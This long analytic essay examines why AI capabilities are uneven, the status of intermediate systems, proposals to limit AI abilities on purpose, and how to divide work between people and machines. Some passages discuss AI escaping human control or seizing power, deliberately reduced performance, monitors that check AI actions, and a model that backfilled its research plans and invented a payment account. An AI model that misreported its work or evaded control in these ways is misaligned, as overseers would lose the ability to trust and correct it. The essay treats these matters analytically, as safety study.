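The oldest explanation is Moravec's paradox. In the 1980s, Hans Moravec and other researchers noticed that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests but couldn't see and move as well as a one-year-old. Moravec argued that natural selection has refined sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills are extremely sophisticated, but they feel effortless because people use them unconsciously. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. It feels difficult because people aren't very good at it, and there may be less of it to reproduce in a machine.

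Robots fit this explanation well, succeeding at only 12% of real household tasks according to figures in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. Other abilities fit it badly. Recognising faces is an ancient skill, but *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) lists it with visual perception and understanding language among the abilities that AI has largely mastered. Telling the time from a clock is a recent skill that children learn at school, yet Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that models able to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad couldn't do it reliably. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has objected that the paradox describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and doesn't predict which will be hard. His objection may give too little weight to the evidence from robots, but an ability's evolutionary age is at best a rough guide to how hard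 it is for AI.

A more direct explanation is that models are good at whatever their training covered. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) shows this with the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid to put them in order. Bhatia generated a million random boards, solved them with an ordinary algorithm, and wrote each starting board and its solution as a sequence of symbols. He then trained a small language model from scratch to predict the next symbol, in effect the next move.

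The model learned to solve 99.9% of new random boards. On 2,996 of 3,000 test boards, it played exactly the moves that the algorithm would have played. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has over ten trillion arrangements. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from the solution, it made several wrong moves and then selected a tile that couldn't move. It also failed to stop when the puzzle was already solved. It gave its first mistakes a probability of more than 97%, so its confidence didn't indicate that they were wrong.

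The reason is that random boards are almost never easy. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a training set of one million boards probably contained none. Every solution ends with an easy position, so the model had in a sense finished the puzzle a million times, but it had always reached that position after a long series of moves. People learn on easy boards first, so nobody would think to check whether an expert could solve one.

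This tiny model was trained on one puzzle, while commercial models learn from far more varied data. But the evidence is unusually clean because Bhatia knew exactly what was in the training data. It shows that a gap in the data can be enough to produce a bizarre weakness, even when evolution plays no part.

Mineault and colleagues apply the same idea to large models. Text records what people did or concluded but seldom how they got there, so it rarely shows someone noticing a mistake, changing strategy or having a sudden insight. They call these missing abilities "cognitive dark matter" and count common sense, lifelong learning and emotional intelligence among them. Their main example is a web app for practising chess endgames in which one move wins. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could all write the hundreds of lines of code, but they couldn't reliably complete the task from a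 single prompt, most often because the positions they supplied were invalid. In one case the app had loaded a chess library that could have checked the positions, but the model never used it to do so. A novice programmer would struggle with the code but would at least check that the endgames worked.

The proposed remedy is to train models on records of thinking as well as its results, such as eye movements, thoughts spoken aloud during a task, and brain recordings. In support, Mineault and colleagues show that the largest brain-imaging datasets mostly cover vision and language, which AI already does well, and contain little on the abilities it lacks. But companies didn't build their language models from brain scans, so gaps in these datasets can't explain the models' weaknesses. The overlap may only mean that neuroscientists and AI researchers both began with what was easiest to measure.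 The examples of failure are better evidence, although they don't show that data about thinking would fix the problem.

Karpathy's *Verifiability* offers a different explanation, based on what a model can practise. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This works best when the model can start again after each attempt, making many attempts is practical, and a program can mark them automatically. Mathematics and programming meet all three conditions. Creative and strategic work mostly doesn't, so models have to improve at it by imitation or through gains that carry over from other skills. *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026) predicts peaks of ability in and around areas with checkable answers.

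Since then, AI's most striking advances have been in mathematics, as this explanation would suggest. Shu (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, puts a similar idea into mathematical form. Shu treats training as a limited budget of changes to a model and proves that, within this theory, if the budget stays concentrated on a few abilities, the gains across abilities must be uneven by at least a minimum amount. Making the model larger need not remove this unevenness, but directing some of the budget to neglected abilities can revive them. The theory also allows for training on one ability to improve another.

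That last possibility matters because the spillover seems to be large. Zhou and colleagues found that training models to reason at length also raised their scores for understanding people. AI systems also out-argue champion debaters by text, although persuasion, unlike arithmetic, has no checkable answers. Checkable answers therefore explain AI's greatest strengths better than its weaknesses. Missing experience is a better explanation for the weaknesses, including those of robots, since the internet contains an enormous amount of text but very little about how much force it takes to fold a towel.

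### Is the unevenness shrinking?

Some of the best-known gaps have closed. In December 2025, One Useful Thing listed fairly simple visual puzzles and running a vending machine among AI's weaknesses. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* describes a shop at Anthropic run by an AI. The AI stocked metal cubes at customers' request without looking up what they cost, so it sold them at a loss, and it sometimes invented the account to which customers should send their money. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had almost mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games, harder successors to the visual puzzles on which Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than people.

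Mollick's trials of Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 illustrate the unevenness that remained. He writes in One Useful Thing that it is no longer a matter of simple errors or invented facts, which makes it harder to describe. When he asked the model to launch a business to earn him $20,000 a year, it considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 governments to produce the first issues, and put the chance of success at 20% to 40%. Mollick would have been impressed by the plan if a team of his MBA students had written it. He stopped the trial before learning whether the model could run the business, because he worried that it would take money without providing anything of quality in return.

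The clearest weaknesses were in taste and judgement. After Mollick called the first version of the literature website boring and asked for something beautiful, the model made a children's game about ringing bells. It confidently explained the rhythm of poems without considering what the course's original teacher, the poet W. H. Auden, had written about them. In a research project, he told it to decide on its methods in advance, but it wrote some of the plans after it had earlier results. Mollick admits he can't always tell whether such a problem is a weakness of the model, a difference in taste or his failure to say what he wanted.

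These are one person's trials, on tasks he chose, but they suggest that AI's weakest abilities have improved and that the remaining gaps are harder to test for. They also fit the argument of Experimental History's *Infinite midwit*, an April 2026 essay that divides intelligence into an objective kind, for problems with checkable solutions, and a subjective kind, for questions like how to live a good life. The essay holds that AI has only the first kind and lacks the second as much as it did in 2022. This seems too strong, since Mollick found playfulness and cleverness in a short film that Fable 5.2 made from a single prompt. And if nobody can validate subjective intelligence, as the essay maintains, it is hard to see how anyone could establish that AI hasn't gained any since 2022.

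Measurements are less encouraging than Mollick's impressions, though each has problems. For each model, Mineault and colleagues compare *t*₅₀, the length of task it completes half the time, with *t*₈₀, the length it completes 80% of the time. A task's length is how long it takes a person. If a model were equally likely to go wrong in every minute of work, *t*₈₀ divided by *t*₅₀ would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were close to that. From GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos, the ratio has stayed at about 0.2, while *t*₅₀ has grown 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours. The ratio for people is about 0.04.

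Mineault and colleagues conclude that newer models make fewer mistakes at each step but are no better at recovering from them. If a model and a person each complete 80% of one-hour tasks, the ratios imply that the model's success rate falls to 50% on 5-hour tasks and the person's on 25-hour tasks. Whether a lower ratio is better depends on the success rate at which the two are matched. If both instead had a *t*₅₀ of 16 hours, the model would complete 80% of tasks that take about three hours, while the person would do so only for tasks of about 40 minutes. The steady ratio is good evidence that models still fail in a different pattern from people, but not that they are less reliable overall.

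In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) found that stronger models' performance varied more from question to question. They tested 30 versions of 19 models on 155 open-ended scientific questions, such as how to detect a new force of nature, and asked for more ideas until one was incoherent or too similar to an earlier one. Weak models produced few ideas on every question, while the strongest produced many on some questions and very few on others. Some of this extra variation is to be expected, because the score has no upper limit and a model that averages 30 ideas has far more room to vary than one that averages three. The models date from 2025 or earlier. The study also had no human baseline, so it measures variation between questions, not jaggedness as Morris and colleagues define it.

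Nobody seems to have published *J* for a series of models on one broad, fixed list of skills, which would answer the question more directly. Those results would still need careful interpretation, because the models' best skills are improving too. A model that can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis is far beyond any sensible cap in mathematics, so its measured *J* could fall as its weaker skills improved, even while the actual gap between its best and worst skills grew.

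Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they acknowledge that a sufficiently advanced system might direct its own learning and remove its weaknesses. One obstacle to this is that a system can't set out to repair a weakness it doesn't detect, and Fable 5.2 didn't detect the faults in its own work. Mollick wonders "a bit anxiously" how long this phase of jaggedness will continue (One Useful Thing, quoted by Stephen Downes).

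### People as the ruler

Some people think jaggedness depends as much on the observer as on the machine. *Jagged intelligence*, a personal blog post by overconfidence, argues that human ability is just as uneven, and that people don't see this because they measure ability against their own. Morris and colleagues also call the concept anthropocentric. *From AGI to ASI* adds that, with ideal algorithms, intelligence on a universal measure rises smoothly with computing power, even if a particular system's profile looks jagged next to a human one.

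The point is right about the definition. *J* makes the human average smooth by construction, just as dividing by human scores makes the human profile a circle on a radar chart. The universal measure is less relevant because it is an average, which can rise smoothly while its components change erratically.

But some of the unevenness doesn't depend on comparing models with people. Bhatia's model could finish a puzzle in 88 moves but couldn't finish one that needed a single move. The number of moves is a property of the puzzle, so this profile would look strange by any measure. The same is true of a model that changes its answer when the question changes in a way that doesn't matter. *Jagged Intelligence*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in The Yale Review, describes a test in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to school mathematics problems, such as a note that five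 of the kiwis someone had picked were rather small. All the models they tested did substantially worse.

Mitchell claims more broadly that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. This is compatible with the studies described earlier, in which one factor explained more of the variation among AI models than among people, because the two findings concern different predictions. A model that beats its rivals at mathematics will probably beat them at programming too. But its mathematics score doesn't predict whether it can do something that nearly every person good at mathematics can do, such as ignoring an irrelevant detail like the size of a kiwi.

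Comparing AI with humans remains useful, but it is also misleading. Mitchell points out that exams written for people rest on unstated assumptions, such as that the candidate hasn't memorised a large part of the internet. People make many similar assumptions at work. An employer who hires a lawyer able to draft a contract can assume that the lawyer will remember tomorrow what the client said today, but it would have been a mistake to assume this of GPT-5.

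## Arguments for intermediate systems

GPT-5, which combined excellent mathematics with no lasting memory, was an intermediate system: broadly able, but behind people or specialised machines at some skills. People make three claims about such systems that are easy to confuse:

- They come before any fully general system.
- They are enough to have very large effects.
- Developers should build them on purpose, by leaving some abilities out.

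A reader can accept any of these claims and reject the others. If the intermediate period lasted only a few months, for example, such systems would come first but have little time to change anything. Someone who expects them to have enormous effects might still oppose building them.

### Why they come first

The argument has three premises:

1. AI reaches the human level at different times in different skills.
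2. After reaching that level in a skill, AI keeps improving at it.
3. A system is general only once it has reached the human level in every skill on the list.

If all three are true, the first general system will already be better than people at its other skills when it matches them at the last one. Until then, AI systems will be intermediate, ahead of people on some skills and behind on others.

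Intermediate systems can arise even if all skills improve at the same rate. Suppose the median adult scores 50 in each of three skills, and a series of AI systems starts at 45, 30 and 10 and gains five points a year in each. The systems reach 50 in the first skill after one year, in the second after four and in the third after eight. They are intermediate for the seven years between the first and the last, and the first general system scores 85, 70 and 50. Adding a fourth skill could lengthen the intermediate period but not shorten it.

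*From AGI to ASI* reaches the same conclusion, since current models already outperform people at many tasks and lack only generality.

Training a model in one skill can damage another, so steady improvement isn't guaranteed. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) taught a small language model to do long arithmetic column by column, and an early version lost 16.4 percentage points on a test of following instructions. But a company that notices such a loss can keep the old model or repair the new one, so setbacks like this are more likely to delay a general system than to change the order in which systems appear.

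The intermediate period has already begun, so a sudden leap in AI capability would make it short but could not remove it. AI went from failing almost completely at the ARC-AGI-3 games to nearly mastering them in six months, and its remaining gaps might close just as fast.

The conclusion is hard to deny but uninformative, because "intermediate" covers both the first ChatGPT and a future system that can do everything except fold laundry. One proposal, from the time of OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2, calls part of this range "artificial expert intelligence", meaning systems that can do many related tasks but little outside them. The proposal's examples include MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that mastered more than 50 games, although it had to train separately for each.

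The proposal was meant to correct a common forecasting mistake, which is to assume that a difficult task requires AGI and so won't be done any sooner. Someone who thought that a realistic five-minute video of a person talking required AGI, and that AGI was 50 years away, would not have worried about fake videos. The warning was sound, since convincing fake videos arrived long before there was any agreement that AGI had. The name fits today's models less well, because their gaps aren't confined to tasks outside a related group. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, had trouble judging its own work in both economics and literature.

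### Must a general system match specialised machines?

Yampolskiy's stricter definition of AGI requires a general system to match not only people but also every specialised machine. Language models clearly don't match specialised machines at chess. *LLM CHESS* (2025) rated the strongest model it tested, OpenAI's o3, at about 758, only slightly better than an average player. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* acknowledges that specialised engines would beat every leading language model.

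The models have improved a great deal since. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimated ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, neither of which was the newest model at the time. These ratings use the scale of the chess site Lichess, where the median grandmaster is rated 2730, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. A neural network from the engine Leela Chess Zero, playing without search, is rated 2987 on the same scale, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026). The Elo formula predicts that Gemini would score about 1% of the points against it.

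The gap in arithmetic is much smaller. Mohsenvand set 220 problems, with sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of numbers up to 20 digits long, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217 without tools. Its three mistakes were among the 40 longest sums and looked just like its correct answers. A pocket calculator can't display numbers that long, but a simple computer program adds them correctly every time. Language models also need space to write out their working. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes leading models as unable to do five-digit multiplication when they have to answer immediately.

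A model that can use a calculator or chess engine doesn't need to match that tool's abilities on its own. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) argues formally that tools extend what a model can do. Suppose a question's answer is a ten-digit number that the model has never seen and can't work out. The model has a one in ten billion chance of guessing it, and each extra digit makes that chance ten times smaller, but a single search could find the number.

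The model still has to choose the right tool. *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh et al., 2026) gave GPT-5 a chess engine at three strengths and had it pick one to make each move. With accurate descriptions, GPT-5 picked the strongest every time and earned a rating of 2341, close to that engine's setting of 2400. Without descriptions, it picked the strongest only a quarter of the time and its rating fell to 1572. When the engines instead specialised in different stages of the game, GPT-5 chose the best one only 64% of the time, even with accurate descriptions.

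A skill that a model borrows from a tool can also be shallow. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain chess moves to an intermediate player. They scored each model's ability to recognise bad moves from 0 to 100. A model scored high only if it caught most bad moves and rarely condemned good ones. Access to an engine raised GPT-5.4's score from 12.5 to 97.6, but since an engine also supplied the correct answers, this mostly shows that the model could pass on an engine's verdict. GPT-5.4's explanations covered about 44% of the ideas that human experts had noted, with or without the engine. Claude Opus 4.7's coverage rose from 45% to 58% with the tools, but no model covered more than 61%.

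Bhaskar and colleagues built the engine into the model instead. They connected the Leela network to a small language model, so that the language model could use the network's internal representation of the board as it wrote. The combined model, Queen, reached a rating of 2697, almost the level of the median grandmaster. After the first stage of training it was rated 1782, while a version without the network was rated 514 and lost every game. Novaknown reports that removing the network lowers the rating by 2,183 points, but that figure compares the finished model with the first-stage version that lacked the network. Queen is still 290 points weaker than the network alone, and its explanations sometimes mention chess ideas irrelevant to the position.

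Outside games, general systems sometimes match or beat specialised ones. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes a general model that scored 78 on predicting how brightly proteins glow, while a specialised biology model trained on the same underlying data scored 3. The general model was also larger, which may explain part of the gap. On *FrontierMat* (2026), a set of research problems about materials, a small model adapted to the subject scored 55.4% and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7%, which is too close to show which is better. But *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of 186 papers on data such as tables, graphs and protein structures, found no evidence that language models can generally replace specialised models. It reports that language models often work best when directing specialised ones.

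It therefore seems unreasonable to require a general system to match every specialised machine unaided. It is fairer to test it with the tools people have. Any skill for which a good specialised machine exists is then easy to add. The important abilities, which are harder to add, are choosing a tool, noticing when its answer is wrong and understanding what the answer means.

### Can one strength make up for a weakness?

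People who think intermediate systems are enough for large effects point out that there is usually more than one way to get a result. A machine that is weak at one part of a task may be so strong at another that it succeeds anyway. If so, it could have large effects before it matches people at everything.

The standard example is chess, where Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov even though Kasparov very likely still had better intuition about which positions were promising. Deep Blue made up for this by examining vastly more positions. Similarly, KataGo is better than anyone at ordinary Go, despite its trouble with rings of stones. In the persuasion experiments, AI beat champion debaters by writing more, without being more persuasive per word.

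The same could happen in scientific research, where good judgement about what to try is one of the skills that AI seems to lack. Suppose that one in five of a good researcher's ideas works, but only one in 50 of a machine's. The researcher's chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%.

The machine needs about 110 attempts to reach the same chance, since 1 − 0.98¹¹⁰ is also about 89%. Its poor judgement hardly matters if each attempt takes almost no time or money.

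Making many attempts and keeping the best works only if each attempt takes few resources, someone can recognise a success, and failures do little harm. Chess meets all three conditions, because a computer can examine a bad move without playing it and the rules determine who has won. Proving theorems meets them too if software can check the proofs. But a surgeon can't try 110 operations on one patient, and a company can't try 110 strategies and keep the best.

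Opponents of the argument point out that one missing skill can block a whole job. Mathematical ability doesn't help a carer who can't lift someone out of bed. *From AGI to ASI* predicts that any mental work that still needs people will become an economic bottleneck as machines take over the rest. It adds that bottlenecks increase the pressure to automate that work too.

Each side is right about some effects. Replacing an employee usually requires all the skills in the job, or a colleague to supply the missing ones. Many other large effects require only a few skills. *From AGI to ASI* mentions AI systems that found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, any of which could let an ordinary user take control of a machine. Another system converted a 500,000-line program into a different programming language in under two weeks. None of these systems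 needed all of a programmer's skills.

Falling costs strengthen the case for intermediate systems. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 in six years. Even if AI never gained another ability, far more people could afford to use the ones it has. This assumes the trend continues, and lower costs would help only with work AI can already do.

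In *Forget AGI if AI models stay inconsistent with jagged skills*, Das reports a speech that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, gave in India on 20 February 2026. Bengio said that if AI's abilities stay uneven, the idea of a single moment when it reaches the human level is "meaningless", because systems will be very weak in some ways and dangerous in the wrong hands. He wants scientists to test directly for dangerous abilities, which AI may already have. Days earlier, Demis Hassabis had estimated that AGI was about five to eight years away.

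Bengio is right that AI could be dangerous before it reaches AGI. A model that can't fold a towel may still be able to break into a bank's computers. For each possible effect, such as faster AI research, mass unemployment or an attempt to seize power, it makes more sense to identify the skills required and test for those. But calling the moment of reaching AGI "meaningless" goes too far. If people keep a job only because AI lacks one skill, it matters a great deal when AI acquires it. If many jobs depend on the same missing skill, such as learning from experience over months, its acquisition could feel very much like a single moment.

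### Leaving abilities out on purpose

Some researchers go further and recommend that developers build systems that lack certain abilities. Their designs differ, but they share an argument with four premises:

1. The worst outcomes, such as people losing control of AI, require a particular combination of abilities.
2. Most of the benefits don't require that combination.
3. Developers can build a system that lacks part of the combination and keep it that way.
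4. Few enough developers will build the full combination that the restraint of the rest makes a difference.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, pictures advanced AI as a large collection of services, each of which does a defined task with limited resources and time. A translation service, for example, returns a translation and stops, so it has no reason to make long-term plans. The collection as a whole is general, and it includes services that develop new services. *Comprehensive AI Services*, an encyclopedia entry on the idea, quotes his view that agents are one kind of product and are not necessary for progress. Society could then have the benefits of a superintelligence without building a single machine that pursues its own aims.

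In *Building Safer AGI by Introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), Michaël Trazzi and Roman Yampolskiy propose limiting an AGI's raw ability instead, to stop it from gaining too great an advantage over people. They would restrict its memory and computing power, or deliberately reduce its performance on some tasks to the human level. The idea of a machine that hides its strength goes back to Alan Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think, though Turing's purpose was to let the machine pass for a person. In a sample conversation, his imagined machine takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gets the answer wrong by 100.

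In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system without the ability to act. One part generates theories that could explain what scientists have observed, and another answers questions by weighting those theories by probability. The system explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Researchers could use it to speed up science, or as a safeguard that checks other AI systems' planned actions.

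An invented example shows why it should consider several theories and not only the likeliest. Suppose a theory with a 90% probability gives a proposed action a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, while a rival theory with a 10% probability gives it a 40% chance. The overall risk is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.1%.

A safeguard that blocks anything above 1% would stop the action, although the likeliest theory considers it safe.

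In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, distinguishes autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would allow AI systems to have any of them but not high levels of all three. He calls that combination AGI, which he takes to stand for "autonomous general intelligence". AlphaFold is highly intelligent in his sense but neither general nor autonomous. A self-driving car is autonomous but does only one thing, and an early chatbot was general but did little without a person's instructions. Aguirre wants governments to prevent systems that combine all three, using limits on computing power and strict legal liability for developers, and to regulate systems with two of them more heavily than those with one.

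These designs leave out different things. Trazzi and Yampolskiy's AGI could still pursue goals, but less effectively. Scientist AI could be far more knowledgeable than any person but would only answer questions. The two proposals therefore fail in different ways, so evidence against one isn't necessarily evidence against the other.

### Whether the limits would last

Competition is the most obvious threat. An AI that can run a business unsupervised is worth more to its owner than one that only answers questions about business, so a company that leaves autonomy out may lose customers to one that doesn't. Developers have mostly trained one large model and adapted it to many tasks, and they increasingly sell it as an agent. Drexler's picture would more naturally suggest a separate system for each task.

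But competition doesn't always favour generality. The small model that kept up with Astra on materials problems should be much cheaper to run, and a laboratory that studies only materials has little reason to pay for anything else. Narrow systems can win customers who don't need the missing abilities. Autonomy is harder to leave out, because almost everyone would like to do less work. Aguirre proposes binding every developer by law, which would remove the disadvantage of restraint if enough governments agreed to the law and enforced it.

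Another company or a customer can also put the missing ability back. Someone who wants an agent could repeatedly ask Scientist AI which action would be most likely to achieve a goal, and connect its answers to a program that carries them out. Making a system bad at arithmetic is pointless if it can call a calculator. Limits on memory and speed do little if people can run a million copies that work together.

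Hallinan and colleagues' chess experiment suggests that combining parts takes some effort, because GPT-5 lost 769 rating points when nobody told it what its tools did. But accurate descriptions are easy to write, and GPT-5 recovered part of the loss without them, reaching a rating of 1756 with a method that revised the descriptions based on earlier games. Drexler's services are especially easy to recombine because they are designed to work together. *From AGI to ASI* describes a possible future in which specialist and generalist systems organise themselves through something like a market, and treats groups of AI systems as one route to superintelligence. Drexler could reply that people would still decide which services to connect, but that holds only if they don't hand the decision to another service.

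A model may gain abilities that no one tried to add, because training in one skill can improve others, an effect called spillover. *ChessArena* (2025) reports that a language model trained on chess also improved on programming and mathematics tests. If the same is true of dangerous skills, leaving them out of the training data won't reliably keep them out of the model. A developer who wanted a good chemistry tutor that knew nothing about chemical weapons would still have to test it for that knowledge.

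Mohsenvand's arithmetic model is a more hopeful example. He put the new skill in a small added component with a switch. With the switch off, the model's calculations were bit-for-bit identical to the original's. A developer could use the same method to give a sensitive skill to approved users only. However, the method works because the skill is in a separate component, so it can't switch off an ability that the original model already had. The most worrying abilities, such as planning and persuasion, are probably spread throughout a model.

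Removing an ability could also damage other, useful ones. A later version of the arithmetic model largely kept its ability to follow instructions but scored 5.8 points lower on school word problems. If a company finds its restricted model noticeably worse at ordinary work, it will be tempted to lift the restriction.

The case for restraint is therefore strongest for limits on whole systems, such as what a product may do without a person's approval, and weakest for limits on what a model knows. Laws can cover products, harnesses and the number of copies, but none of the four designs fully deals with people who download a model and build their own harness.

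### Are uneven systems safer?

A system with serious weaknesses may need people to make up for them, which gives people a chance to stop it. Morris and colleagues describe this as one of two opposite possibilities. A very uneven system might be unable to carry out a complex plan across several fields by itself, so it would be less likely to escape human control than a system equally good at everything. For example, an AI that could write a perfect computer virus but couldn't keep track of a plan for more than an hour would pose little threat alone.

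The other possibility is what they call the "Golem Problem", after the clay servant of Jewish legend that carries out orders without understanding them. A system could have enormous power in one field without the common sense to use it safely. If told to cut a power company's costs, it might find a brilliant way to run the grid with no reserves, without considering what happens in a storm. Greater all-round competence would make such accidents less likely.

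People can also cause harm with a system that depends on them. A criminal can supply the planning that a model lacks and use its skill at finding software flaws. Das cites a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and reports that criminal groups already use general-purpose AI. Ordinary users can cause harm by accident, because impressive results in one field may lead them to trust a system in others. Morris and colleagues call this overtrust, and it weakens the argument that people will catch a system's mistakes.

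A system's risks depend far more on which abilities it lacks than on how uneven its skill profile is. Morris and colleagues compare a model that is persuasive but often wrong with one that is good at hacking and easily persuaded to ignore its safety rules. The two could have the same jaggedness index, but the main risk from the first is misinformation, while the main risk from the second is cyberattacks. Being unable to act without approval probably makes a system safer, but being unable to fold laundry does not.

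They also expect serious attacks to require several skills at once, such as reasoning, programming and knowledge of the target. So they want developers to track a model's weakest skills as well as its strongest, since improvement in the weakest may be an early sign that the model can combine its skills into a complete plan.

Accidental weaknesses are a poor basis for safety because they may not last. A new harness, a clearer tool description or the next version of a model can remove one within months. If a company argues that its model is safe because it plans badly, the company has to retest the model's planning after each change, with the best tools an attacker could give it.

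## Complementary skills and the division of work

The obvious rule for dividing work between people and machines, giving each task to whichever does it better, is wrong in some cases. Engineers were trying it decades before language models existed, but their lists of which tasks should go to each did not last.

### Fitts's list

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control. It listed six things that people seemed to do better than the machines of the time, and five that machines seemed to do better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints all 11 entries. The last column of the table updates them.

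| Ability | Ahead in 1951 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | People | Instruments detect far fainter signals |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | People | Machines lead at many, such as faces |
| Improvising and working flexibly | People | Mixed: AI masters unfamiliar games, but robots fail at most housework |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | People | Databases lead, but GPT-5 stored nothing between sessions |
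| Reasoning from examples to a general rule | People | No clear human lead since machine learning |
| Exercising judgement | People | Mixed, and still a weak point of the best models |
| Reacting fast and applying great force precisely | Machines | Machines |
| Repetitive, routine tasks | Machines | Machines |
| Storing information briefly, then erasing it | Machines | Machines |
| Deduction and calculation | Machines | Machines, though language models slip on long sums |
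| Doing many things at once | Machines | Machines |

The list's claims about human strengths have held up much worse than its claims about machine strengths. *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List* (de Winter and Hancock, 2015) reports a survey in which 249 engineering students and 2,948 people online judged each entry. They rated machines above humans at detection, perception and long-term memory, where Fitts had favored humans. The survey measured opinions rather than performance, but it came years before ChatGPT.

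Fitts's report warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". Such lists age as machines improve, but also because "machines" covers systems with opposite strengths, such as a database that stores everything and a chatbot that keeps nothing from the day before. People change as well. Hernández-Orallo notes that they remember fewer facts now that they can look them up, and that automation gives them new tasks, such as setting goals for a system and monitoring it.

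By 1962 Fitts was calling his own list "trivial and somewhat misleading". He now thought that if psychologists understood how a person performs a task, engineers could presumably build a machine to do it at least as well. The human half of the list would then contain only tasks that nobody yet understood. Machine learning has since shortened even that list, because programs now learn from examples to do things that nobody can explain.

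### Licklider's partnership

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed that people and computers should think through problems together. People would set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. People would also handle rare situations the program didn't cover.

In 1957, Licklider kept a record of his working hours. About 85% of the time he counted as thinking went to preparation, such as searching, calculating and plotting graphs. He once spent several hours putting the results of six experiments into comparable form, and then needed only seconds to see what he wanted to know. If a computer had done all his preparation instantly, he would have worked about 6.7 times as fast (1 / 0.15). Better preparation couldn't have sped him up any further, because the remaining 15%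 was his own thinking.

Licklider's "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960) drew on a record of his own working hours, and he wasn't sure it was typical. Computers did take over the plotting and calculating it described, but other parts of his division of labour have failed. He expected computers to be clearly secondary at diagnosis and pattern recognition, and he reserved forming hypotheses for people, though computers now do that too. His assignment of judging results to people has held up better, since Claude Fable 5.2 still had trouble seeing what was wrong with its own work.

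Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary. He conceded that machines would eventually do most thinking better than people, and cited a study group's estimate that machines would do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. That left about 15 years to use the partnership, though he added that it could be 10 or 500.

### When the machine is better at everything

De Winter and Dodou defend Fitts's list as a description of what engineers do, which is to automate a task when a machine does it better. But this rule can be bad advice, because a person may have a useful job even if a machine is better at every part of the work. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it is also why a country can gain from trade with one that makes everything more efficiently.

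Suppose a machine writes a report in 1 hour and checks one in 2, while a person needs 10 hours to write one and 4 to check one. The machine is faster at both. But each report it checks takes time in which it could have written two, whereas a person who checks a report gives up only 4/10 of a written one. The person should therefore check. If each has 40 hours a week and every report needs writing and checking, the output is:

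| Arrangement | Finished reports a week |
|---|---|
| Machine alone | 13.3 |
| Both work, person only writes | 14.7 |
| Each writes and checks their own | 16.2 |
| Both work, person only checks | 20 |

In the best arrangement, the machine writes 20 reports and checks 10 of them, and the person checks the other 10. Hiring the person as a checker raises output by half, even though the machine checks twice as fast as the person.

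The argument depends on machine hours being scarce. If the company can run a second copy of the machine, it gets another 13.3 reports a week without hiring anyone. The person's check takes four hours and saves two hours of machine time, so the company gains only if an hour of the person's work costs less than half an hour of machine time. If machine time costs $10 an hour, the company would pay the person at most $5 an hour, and if it costs $1, at most 50 cents. Comparative advantage ensures that the person can do something useful, but it doesn't guarantee them a living wage.

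The example also covers only speed. A person who catches errors the machine would miss adds value beyond the time saved, so it matters how accurate the two can be together.

### Two opinions on one case

Suppose a person answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a machine answers 90% correctly. If their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more or less likely, the results are:

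| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 72% | 8% |
| Person wrong | 18% | 2% |

At least one of them is right 98% of the time, so choosing between their answers can give at most 98% accuracy. Reaching that limit requires choosing the correct answer whenever only one of them is right.

They disagree on 26% of questions, and the machine is right in 18/26, or 69%, of those cases. If whoever decides picks the right answer in a share *s* of the disagreements, the team's accuracy is

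72% + 26% × *s*.

Settling disagreements by coin toss gives 85% accuracy, which is worse than the machine's 90% alone. To beat the machine, the decider has to be right in more than 69% of disagreements.

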